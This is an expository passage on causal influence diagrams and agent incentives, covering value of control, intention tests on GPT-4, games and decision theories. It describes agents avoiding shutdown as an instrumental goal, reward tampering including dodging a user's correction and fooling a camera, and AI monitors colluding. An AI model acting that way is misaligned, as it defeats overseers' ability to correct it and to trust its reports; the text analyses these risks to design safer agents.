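Shachter observed in 1986 that a variable can have value of control only if it is an ancestor of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues extend this to a complete criterion. A single-decision diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. In the fitness tracker example, if the system observes an estimate of walking distance, the estimate meets Shachter's condition. It is an ancestor of fitness because it can affect the recommended calorie intake. But the system also observes the step count, which makes the estimate nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction omits the estimate's link to the decision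 and controlling the estimate has no value.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues also use the tracker to illustrate two ways control can help. Making the user more active improves fitness directly. Upgrading the tracker's firmware makes the step count more accurate, which improves fitness only because the system can then recommend a better calorie intake. Value of control also differs from value of information. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system would benefit from seeing them, but dirtying them without exercise would not improve fitness.

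The proof that the criterion is sound reuses a result about response incentives. Suppose that the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to a utility node, but the agent is given control over $X$. Some optimal policy then uses only requisite observations. Under that policy, $X$ cannot affect utility, so the policy would achieve the same utility if the agent had no control over $X$.

For the other half of the proof, suppose that there is a path. If it avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0 and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. An agent that can set $X$ to 1 raises its utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, the construction with hidden coins applies again, with $X$ normally set to 0 so that it erases the observation the agent needs. By setting $X$ to 1, the agent restores the observation and can raise its utility from 0 to 1.

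### Why value of control overstates what an agent will do

An agent may benefit from controlling something it cannot influence. In the grade predictor, control over the grades would raise accuracy from 0.8 to 1, since the predictor could give every student a high grade and predict accordingly. But its predictions do not affect the grades. Everitt and colleagues also analyse a fuller diagram of the recommender, which includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. They find that the diagram admits value of control for both, although no post can change either.

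The 2019 preprint by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used the term "intervention incentive" for positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that a chess program would then always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it could not make this happen. They replaced the term with "control incentive", which requires that the agent can both influence the variable and benefit from doing so. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Student illness and attendance both affect test results, but the lecturer's decision affects only attendance, so of the two, only attendance can have a control incentive.

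In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed this concept "instrumental control incentive", because the agent controls the variable as a means of obtaining utility. They also returned to the older name "value of control" for what the preprint had called an "intervention incentive".

Value of control, the earlier concept, can still help a designer decide which variables to protect in case the agent has more influence than the diagram shows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues accept that an agent cannot influence a variable upstream of its decision if the diagram is literally correct, but diagrams are approximations. For example, a player of Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves, which few people drawing a diagram of the game would have anticipated.

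### Influence through a variable

Let $\mathrm{pa}^D$ be the values that the agent observes before deciding. An instrumental control incentive is present on $X$ in this context if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent normally expects. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if it made its usual decision but $X$ took the value that $d$ would have produced.

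For opinion in the recommender example, with the apolitical post as $d$, the two values are the 0.42 and 0.78 clicks from the first section. Because these differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It also has one on clicks, but only because clicks are its utility.

In mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome, the difference of −0.36 is a natural indirect effect. It is how much clicks would change if replacing the political post with the apolitical one affected them only through users' opinions. Carey and colleagues note that a control incentive requires such an effect to be nonzero under every optimal policy. The effect depends on the policy because polarised users click more on political posts but less on apolitical ones. If the system showed the apolitical post, giving users the opinions that result from the political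 post would lower clicks from 0.48 to 0.42.

A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

The criterion is sound because the two expectations are equal when there is no such path. In that case, either the decision does not affect $X$, so $X$ would have had the same value under any alternative decision, or $X$ does not affect utility, so changing its value does not change expected utility.

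Now suppose there is such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. The only optimal decision is 1, which earns a utility of 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, utility would be 0, so the incentive is present.

Any variable that passes this test also passes the test for value of control, because a path that starts after the decision cannot lead back to it and so remains in the minimal reduction. But an instrumental control incentive does not guarantee value of control in a particular model, because the agent may already have all the influence it wants. If the political post polarised every user, the recommender would already get 0.9 clicks and would gain nothing from further control over opinion. The incentive would remain, because users with the opinions they would hold after the apolitical post would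 click at a rate of only 0.42.

The criterion also applies to systems meant only to make predictions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. People act on what they read, so a path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt within a week might cause the bankruptcy and earn the system its reward. The grade predictor lacks such a path, but would have one if teachers saw the predictions and gave more attention to students with high predicted grades.

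### Side effects

In the variant of the recommender where clicks depend only on the post (0.9 for political, 0.5 for apolitical), the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But it still polarises 80% of its users, so the harm to them is the same.

Carey introduces impact incentives to cover such side effects. The modeller chooses a baseline policy and a measure of distance between values of a variable. There is an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance, on average, from the value it would have had under the baseline. The recommender has an impact incentive on opinion if the baseline is to show the apolitical post, whether or not opinion affects clicks, but not if the baseline is to show the political post.

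A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the decision affects both that variable and some utility node. The variable does not need a path to utility. Both effects are necessary because no policy can change a variable that the decision does not affect, and if the decision does not affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not have any impact.

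The size of the impact can be harder to determine than an effect on utility. In the original model, the two posts would give 60% of users different opinions. Under the altered functions from the first section, they would give all users different opinions, even though the click rate is still 0.42. Carey notes that comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, instead of each user's opinion, can avoid the problem. An experiment can measure the share of polarised users, which is 0.8 under one policy and 0.2 under the other.

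The distinction affects what a designer should do. A path-specific objective excludes the effect on utility through opinion, which removes the incentive to influence opinion but still permits side effects. A penalty on impact discourages both. But as Carey points out, it also makes the system's utility depend on opinion, and so creates an instrumental control incentive to keep opinion close to the baseline.

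### Intending an outcome

Incentives depend on what all optimal policies have in common, whereas intention concerns why a particular agent chose its policy. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used influence diagrams with causal edges to define intention in human moral decisions. They identified the intended variables by hypothetically deleting nodes. Everitt and colleagues consider this definition more refined than an instrumental control incentive, because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. However, they think it is not properly formalised and may not apply to every diagram.

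Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed formal definitions of intention in 2018. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adopts their account of intending to influence a variable but rejects their account of intending a particular outcome, which requires the outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. In the paper's example, a video recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which yields the highest watch time. The recommender cannot cause the user to fall asleep, yet under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intends the user to watch only in those cases, and not when its choice of video makes the user watch.

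Ward and colleagues instead say that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

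The definition of intention has two refinements. An agent may act for several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone. For example, a donor may want to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction. The definition therefore allows the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, provided that none of them is superfluous. The guarantee also applies only for the values of the noise where it is needed, so an agent doesn't count as intending an outcome that would have happened whatever it did.

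The model must represent what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted but did not intend it when he hit the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. In particular, the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had decided differently.

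Carey calls this additive intent, because it gives a worse policy the influence of a better one and tests whether the worse policy then does as well. He adds a subtractive version, which takes the influence away from the better policy and tests whether it then does as badly as the worse one. The table below applies both tests to opinion in four versions of the recommender. The political post is optimal in all of them and always polarises 80% of users. The numbers are expected clicks.

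| Version | Political post | Apolitical post | Political post, opinion as after apolitical | Apolitical post, opinion as after political | Result for opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Incentive; subtractive intent only |
| Only opinion matters (0.9 if polarised, 0.3 if not) | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.78 | Incentive; both kinds of intent |
| Only the post matters (0.9 political, 0.5 apolitical) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | No incentive; no intent |
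| Polarisation reduces clicks (political post: 0.6 if polarised, 0.9 if not; apolitical post: 0.3) | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.30 | Incentive; no intent |

When only opinion matters, the apolitical post would do just as well as the political one if it polarised the same users, so the system intends to polarise them. It intends this only for the 36% of users who are polarised by the political post but not by the apolitical one, and who click only if polarised.

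The original version is more troublesome. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the system intends the clicks but not the polarisation, even though the political post would lose to the apolitical one if it did not polarise more users. If the polarisation were guaranteed, the system would still show political posts, because polarised users rarely click on apolitical ones. Ward and colleagues want their definition to satisfy means-end consistency, a requirement from Hal Ashton's work on algorithmic intent that whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means. The definition works well when the means can be separated from the rest of the plan, but here the same post creates the polarisation and gains clicks from it. The subtractive test gives the more natural answer, since without its influence on opinion the political post would fall from 0.78 to 0.42, below the apolitical post's 0.48.

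### Testing for intention in trained systems

Outside observers cannot easily tell what a trained system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when an intervention guarantees that outcome. They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree for a system that chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from its usual policy only when necessary. For other systems, the behavioural definition may ascribe intentions that the system does not have, since it can apply to anything that adapts to a change.

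Ward and colleagues first apply their definition of intention to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters later put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. Ruling out the coin as one reason among several would require testing many combinations of outcomes, which they consider infeasible in practice. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course when the coin was in front of it, so by their definition it intended to get the coin.

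They then test GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They give it a scenario, record its response, and alter the scenario so that some outcome has already happened or is certain to happen. If the new response differs in meaning, they treat this as evidence that the model intended the outcome.

In one dialogue, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends aspirin, provided the user isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues infer that its first response was intended to get the user medical attention.

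In another test, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit and keeps hinting if the user mentions an apple, but stops if the user has already mentioned a banana. When it is also told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tries to elicit "monkey" and then "banana", and its written reasoning describes this plan.

These are individual example dialogues, not success rates over many trials, and interpreting them takes judgment. The response to "apple" differs in wording and content from the original, but Ward and colleagues count the policy as unchanged because GPT-4 is still trying to elicit "banana".

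Ward and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition, in which GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have led it to give more weight to harmlessness. The test requires an intervention that guarantees one outcome and changes nothing else, but a sentence added to a prompt also gives the model new information. The ambulance example is open to the same doubt, because GPT-4 may consider aspirin appropriate once professional help is coming.

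### Does an incentive amount to an instrumental goal?

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Carey presents instrumental control incentives as a formal version of this idea. Researchers such as Steve Omohundro have argued that advanced AI systems would seek to survive and acquire resources because these help with almost any task. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that must fetch coffee, which requires it to get beans and an espresso machine and to avoid being switched off before it finishes. In the robot's diagram, a path leads from its decisions through each of these steps to the coffee.

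Ward and colleagues prove that a diagram admits intention to cause an outcome under exactly the same condition as an instrumental control incentive, namely a path from the decision through the variable to utility. They regard this as a key result connecting intention to instrumental goals. But the condition only establishes what is possible, so the result is weaker than it may sound. All four versions of the recommender fit the same diagram, yet in two of them, under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, either the incentive or the intention is present without the other.

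The last version in the table also shows that an instrumental control incentive need not correspond to a goal. Polarised users click less in that version, and the system polarises them only because political posts are popular enough to make up for it. The incentive is still present because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, not that the agent benefits from influencing the variable. Whether polarisation is a means to more clicks depends on the direction of the difference. It is a means if clicks would fall without the influence on opinion, as in the original version, but if they would rise, polarisation is reducing clicks.

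Even an influence that benefits the agent is a goal only in a limited sense. The incentive depends on what an optimal policy gains, so an imperfectly trained system may never discover it, and a system that does need not represent polarisation as an aim. The incentive also concerns a single objective, whereas Omohundro's argument is about goals that are useful for many objectives. To establish his argument for the coffee robot, one would have to show that avoiding shutdown also helps robots that have other tasks.

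## Several decisions and several agents

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land on 0 or 1 and then writes 0 or 1 on a note. Later, when it can see only the note, it has to guess how the coin landed, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The agent makes two decisions, what to write and what to guess, and the best rule for each depends on the rule for the other. If the agent writes down what it saw, it should later guess the number on the note, but if it writes down the opposite, it should guess the other number.

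Improving one decision rule at a time may not help. An agent that always writes 0 and always guesses 0 earns 0.5 on average. Writing a more informative note wouldn't raise that average, because the agent ignores the note when it guesses. Nor would changing only how it guesses, because the note carries no information. Changing both rules could raise the average to 1. The single-decision theorems avoid this problem because the model specifies every function except one.

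### Sufficient recall

The problem disappears if the agent can still see the coin when it guesses, because the best guess is then whatever the coin shows, regardless of the rule for the note. Diagrams whose decisions can be solved one after another like this are called soluble, or said to have sufficient recall.

To test for solubility, give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$, which stands for the rule used at that decision. The diagram is soluble if there is an ordering $D^1, \ldots, D^n$ of the decisions such that, whenever $j < i$,

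$$\Pi^j \perp \mathbf{U}^{D^i} \mid \mathrm{Pa}^{D^i} \cup \{D^i\}.$$

In words, once we know what the agent observes and does at a decision, knowing the rules it used at earlier decisions doesn't help us predict the utilities it can still affect. We can therefore find the best rule for the last decision first and work backwards.

The test fails when the agent sees only the note. The path from the note's rule to the note, back to the coin and on to utility has a collider at the note, so observing the note opens the path. The reverse order also fails, because the rule for guessing affects utility directly. If the agent also observes the coin, that observation blocks the path and the diagram is soluble.

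If an agent has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers all its past decisions and observations, its diagram is always soluble. A diagram can also be soluble without perfect recall, as when a robot sees the complete current state of its surroundings and so does not need to remember how they got that way.

### Value of information in soluble diagrams

Soluble diagrams have a test for whether an observation can be useful. A chance variable that a decision observes has positive value of information in at least one model if and only if its link to the decision remains in the minimal reduction. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this test in 2000 and proved it sound. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, proves that it is also complete.

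With several decisions, deleting one nonrequisite link can make another nonrequisite, so we keep deleting until none remain. Suppose the agent can see both the coin and the note when it guesses. The note is then nonrequisite for the guess, so we delete the link from note to guess. Before this deletion, the coin was requisite for the note, because the note could affect utility through the guess. Now the note affects nothing, so we can also delete the link from coin to note. The order of deletions does not change the final result.

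The proof needs a new construction because the models with hidden coins from the single-decision case do not always work. Suppose an early decision observes a coin and can pass a message to a later decision, which earns a point for matching the coin. If the later decision also observes the coin, it can match the coin without the message, so the early decision does not need to observe the coin.

The solution is to make the information passed on by the early decision useful for the later one. Suppose two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each hide a random bit. At the early decision, the agent observes the coin and opens one box. At the later decision, it sees the coin, the open box and the bit inside, and then names a box and a bit. It earns one point if the named box contains the named bit, and another if the number of the named box matches the coin. The agent can earn 2 points every time by opening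 the box that matches the coin. If it cannot observe the coin at the early decision, it can do no better than always open box 0. It then earns 2 points when the coin shows 0, but only 1.5 on average when the coin shows 1, because it has to guess the bit in box 1. Its average score is then 1.75, so observing the coin at the early decision raises the average score by 0.25 points. Van Merwijk and colleagues extend this to any number of decisions by giving each relevant information link a similar task.

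One application is a system that acts repeatedly and receives a suggested action from a human before each step. The links from the suggestions remain after the test, so the suggestions can be valuable to the system. This agrees with earlier claims that such a system can learn about its reward from human orders. The theorem covers only value of information, and the paper leaves the extension to value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives for future work.

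It also excludes the value of remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and earns 1 if the choices match. The first choice is requisite for the second, but observing it has no value, because the agent can plan to choose 0 both times.

### What remains open without sufficient recall

The note is useful because its content depends on a coin that the agent can no longer see. Reading the note raises the agent's average earnings from 0.5 to 1. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, use a diagram with this structure to show a gap in the existing theory. The complete test does not apply, because the diagram is insoluble and the observation is itself a decision. Lee and Bareinboim's more general criterion (2020) also fails to settle whether the observation has value.

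Lee and Bareinboim's criterion can prove that some observations are useless even in insoluble diagrams. It has several conditions, and nobody had shown whether all of them are necessary. The first requires, roughly, that the rules for a group of decisions provide no further information about utility once we know the decisions and their remaining observations. Carey and colleagues prove a partial result about this condition for diagrams in which every decision can affect utility and every observation passes the basic test for being requisite. If the condition fails for every observation in such a diagram, then each observation is material in at least one model.

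They could not prove the same for the other conditions, because it is hard to rule out that an agent passes information through its own decisions. In one of their models, an observation raises the best attainable utility from 10.95 to 10.99. But when they add two decisions meant to relay a different value, the agent can also use them to carry the missing information, and so reach the maximum of 11 without the observation. Settling the question would require either a model in which no such scheme works, for each remaining diagram, or a diagram that shows the criterion is incomplete.

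### Games as influence diagrams

If one person writes the note and another makes the guess, the diagram represents a game. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in 2003 to represent games compactly. In these diagrams, each decision and utility node belongs to one agent. A policy profile gives every agent a policy, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

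*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a causal interpretation. In a causal game, the edges correctly predict the effects of interventions under every policy profile. A structural causal game also includes functions and noise, which make it possible to answer counterfactual questions.

The main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system takes as input whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. The worker gains 5 by getting a job, but loses 1 by going to university if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. It neither gains nor loses by rejecting a lazy worker.

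Koller and Milch call one decision rule strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make an optimal choice of the second no longer optimal. Their graphical test, s-reachability, is the solubility test applied to each agent's own utilities. For decisions $D$ and $D'$, the test adds a parent $\Pi^{D'}$ to $D'$. The rule at $D'$ is relevant to the rule at $D$ in some model that fits the graph if and only if $\Pi^{D'}$ is d-connected, given $D$ and its observations, to at least one utility that descends from $D$ and belongs to the agent choosing $D$.

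Applied to the job market, the test gives these results:

- **Is the worker's rule relevant to the firm?** The path runs from the worker's rule to education, back to temperament and on to the firm's utility. Education is a collider that the firm observes, so the path is open and the rule is relevant. What a degree reveals about temperament depends on who chooses to get one.
- **Is the firm's rule relevant to the worker?** The path runs from the firm's rule through the hiring decision to the worker's utility. The worker does not observe the hiring decision beforehand, so this path is also open.

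Each rule is therefore relevant to the other. Letting the firm observe temperament would block the first path, and we could then solve the game in order. The firm would hire only hard workers, and no worker would gain by going to university.

The mutual dependence does not violate sufficient recall, because in a game the condition applies separately to each agent's own decisions. The worker and the firm have one decision each, so both satisfy it. This guarantees that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which agents do any randomising separately at each decision.

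### Mechanism variables

So far, the rules $\Pi^i$ have been used only to test a graph. Hammond and colleagues make them variables in the model. They give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which represents how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. For a decision this is the decision rule, and for any other variable it is a probability distribution or function. In the job market, the proportion of hard workers is the value of one mechanism variable, and the firm's hiring rule is the value of another.

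A mechanised causal graph contains both kinds of variable. Edges between mechanisms show what each decision rule adapts to. For example, the firm's best hiring rule depends on the proportion of hard workers, so an edge leads from that proportion to the hiring rule. The firm's payoffs affect the worker's best rule only through the hiring rule, so no direct edge leads from them to the worker's rule. Later work uses edges of this kind to identify which parts of a system are agents.

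Unlike the original diagram, the mechanised graph may contain cycles, because two agents' rules can depend on each other. There may then be several solutions. If each agent responds optimally to the other, the job market has three kinds of equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires workers without degrees. The worker's average utility is 5.
- Lazy workers stay away from university and half of the hard workers attend. The firm hires all graduates and 80% of other applicants. The worker's average utility is 4.
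- Everybody goes to university. The firm hires all graduates and would hire at most 60% of applicants without degrees. The worker's average utility is 3.5.

### Interventions before and after agents choose

The effect of an intervention in a game depends on whether the agents can adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention takes place before the agents choose their policies, and they know about it when they choose. A post-policy intervention takes place after they choose, so their policies stay the same. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects can reach other agents' decision rules, while a post-policy intervention changes only an ordinary variable.

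Suppose the game is in the third equilibrium, the firm rejects everyone without a degree, and the university then closes. If the hiring system keeps its old rule, it rejects every applicant. If the firm can choose a new rule, it hires everyone, because hiring a random applicant gives it 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, while rejecting one gives it −0.5. The table compares these two outcomes with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. The numbers are average utilities calculated from the payoffs above.

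| Intervention | Worker, old hiring rule | Firm, old hiring rule | Worker, new hiring rule | Firm, new hiring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| University places by lottery | 1.75 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.50 |
| University closes | 0.00 | −0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

Closing the university thus lowers the worker's utility from 3.5 to 0 if the firm cannot adapt, but raises it to 5 if it can. The pre-policy prediction is 5 in every equilibrium, but the post-policy prediction varies. In the first equilibrium nobody attends university, so the closure changes nothing, and in the second the worker still gets an average of 4. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question about a game as a set of answers, with one for each equilibrium.

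The distinction also applies to a single agent, such as the recommender from the first section, which can adapt to depolarised users only if its designers retrain it. In real cases, some agents may learn of a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases, so that each agent responds only to the interventions it can see.

### What a deliberating agent holds fixed

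An agent can also ask what would happen if it acted differently, and philosophers disagree about how it should answer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses several competing views as different operations on a mechanised graph.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the mechanised graph, your decision rule influences both your decision and how the predictor makes its prediction, but your decision does not influence the prediction.

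Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision. This cuts the link from the decision rule to the decision, so the contents of the opaque box stay fixed and taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory treats the decision as evidence. Taking one box suggests the million is there, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule, which also changes the prediction, so it too favours taking one box.

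Two variations distinguish the theories further. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 on seeing it. In the other, you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the table, $D$ is the decision, $\Pi^D$ its rule and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what the agent observes.

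| Theory | Expected utility to maximise | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy of yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d), \mathrm{pa}^D]$ | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d, \mathrm{pa}^D]$ | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\Pi^D=\pi)]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |

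When the boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory switches to recommending both, because you can already see the contents and your choice gives no further evidence about them. Functional decision theory doesn't condition on what you see, so its recommendation still depends on how your rule affected the prediction.

The case of the copy also depends on what counts as a cause. Changing your rule could mean physically changing one running program, which leaves your copy unaffected, or changing what the shared source code computes, which changes the copy's rule too. Functional decision theory uses the second interpretation, so it recommends cooperation. The mechanised graph shows which interpretation has been assumed, but not whether it is right.

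The question has some practical relevance for AI systems because their code can be copied or inspected. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals have AI systems police each other and rely on them not to cooperate. Systems that reasoned as functional decision theory recommends might collude.

### Repeated decisions

The diagrams considered so far contain a fixed set of decisions. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) develop a framework for decisions that recur over time. They extend the structural causal influence model so that it can limit which decisions are possible in a given situation and can have inputs whose distribution it doesn't specify. One model's output can then be another's input. A structural causal decision process repeats such a model and adds a variable that determines how much later utility counts.

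One of their examples is a consumer who divides money between two periods. Suppose the consumer has 100 to spend, with no interest or later income, and spending $c$ gives utility $\sqrt{c}$, with the second period counting half as much as the first. In the second period, the best choice is to spend whatever remains. The consumer's first decision is therefore to choose the $c$ that maximises

$$\sqrt{c} + 0.5\sqrt{100 - c},$$

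which gives $c = 80$ and leaves 20 for later. Savings are the only connection between the two periods, so we can solve the second period separately and use its result in the first. Benthall and Lujan show that splitting a longer problem in this way can make it easier to solve.

They also claim that their processes can represent more than partially observable Markov decision processes, the usual models of repeated decisions by an agent that cannot see its surroundings in full. Those models assume that the agent forms rational beliefs from what it has observed. A structural causal decision process can instead make forming memories part of the problem, so an agent may have to decide what to remember, as the agent with the note does on a small scale. Their framework so far covers only a single agent. Their results concern how to build and solve models, and do not extend the graphical tests for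 incentives to repeated decisions.

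## Redesigning a system to remove an incentive

An agent has an incentive to influence a variable only if a path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. A designer who wants to remove the incentive can therefore try to break the path. In the recommender, the path runs from the post through the user's opinion to clicks. The designer cannot stop posts from affecting opinions, or opinions from affecting clicks, but can choose what the system observes and how to score it in training.

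The simplest change is to remove an observation. Removing the student's school from the grade predictor's inputs stopped its predictions from responding to race, but accuracy fell from 0.8 to 0.5. This would not help with the recommender, which gains by polarising users even though it observes nothing. A designer could instead reward something other than clicks, such as users' ratings of the posts, but this removes the incentive only if ratings don't depend on opinion, and the system may then get fewer clicks. The designer could also keep the reward but calculate it as if the recommendations had not affected users' opinions. This also reduces clicks, and it requires a way to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

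### Reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that maximise a sum of rewards. A program called the reward function calculates these rewards, and it runs on a computer that the agent may be able to affect. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent would gain by changing this program instead of doing its task.

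Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $A_t$ the agent's action and $\Theta_t$ the current settings of the reward function. The reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The designer wants the agent to earn reward by improving the state, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. But the agent can also earn reward by changing the settings, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

The paper's example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly give a reward of +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past, and the agent can reverse either sign by stepping on a certain tile. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The agent can earn at most 1 per time step with the corrected settings, 2 with the initial settings, and 3 if it reverses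 the initial sign for diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner with enough time will therefore make both signs positive and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

The proposed solution is to make the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises the sum of

$$R_t^k = R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

over future times $t$. The action at time $k$ comes too late to change $\Theta_k$, so the path through the settings to the reward disappears. Reversing the sign for diamonds would gain the agent nothing, because it would still count each diamond as −1.

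One indirect path remains, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$, because the agent's next action will serve whatever reward function is in place by then. An agent that takes this path into account has a reason to protect its current settings. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks.

To break this path too, the agent can plan as if it will choose all its later actions by its current reward function and never observe a change to it. This removes an information link from the agent's planning model, though not from the world. The agent then neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. Because the user stands on its direct route, the correction takes place and the agent collects diamonds. If the user had stood elsewhere, the agent would have had no reason to seek the user out.

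The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change the reward function for other reasons, such as to convince others that it will cooperate. The result also assumes that rewards depend only on states, and not on what the reward function will be later. One drawback of the design is that the agent may undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. Another is that the agent has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

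Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's wishes as fixed but unknown, and the user's corrections as evidence about them. Such an agent would seek information directly from the user, but it might do so in unwelcome ways, such as forceful interrogation. It might also ignore a valid correction if its designers had misjudged how corrections relate to wishes.

An agent can also feed the reward function false inputs without changing it, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The causal path then runs through the camera to the reward function's input, so keeping the reward function fixed does not block it. One remedy is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, but the reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. None of these methods ensures that the reward function is correct.

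### Path-specific objectives

The same approach works for variables other than the reward function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines delicate variables as those that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. It proposes scoring each action only by its effects on utility that do not pass through delicate variables.

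Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards and $\mathbf{Z}$ the delicate variables. The path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\, a}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the utility that would result from action $a$ if the delicate variables took the values they would have had after $\bar{a}$. It is a nested counterfactual like the one that defines an instrumental control incentive. Using this utility removes every arrow in the diagram into a delicate variable from the agent's actions or from the rest of the state. The arrows from the rest of the state must also be removed because influence can be indirect. For example, a post might change whom users talk to, and those people might change the users' opinions.

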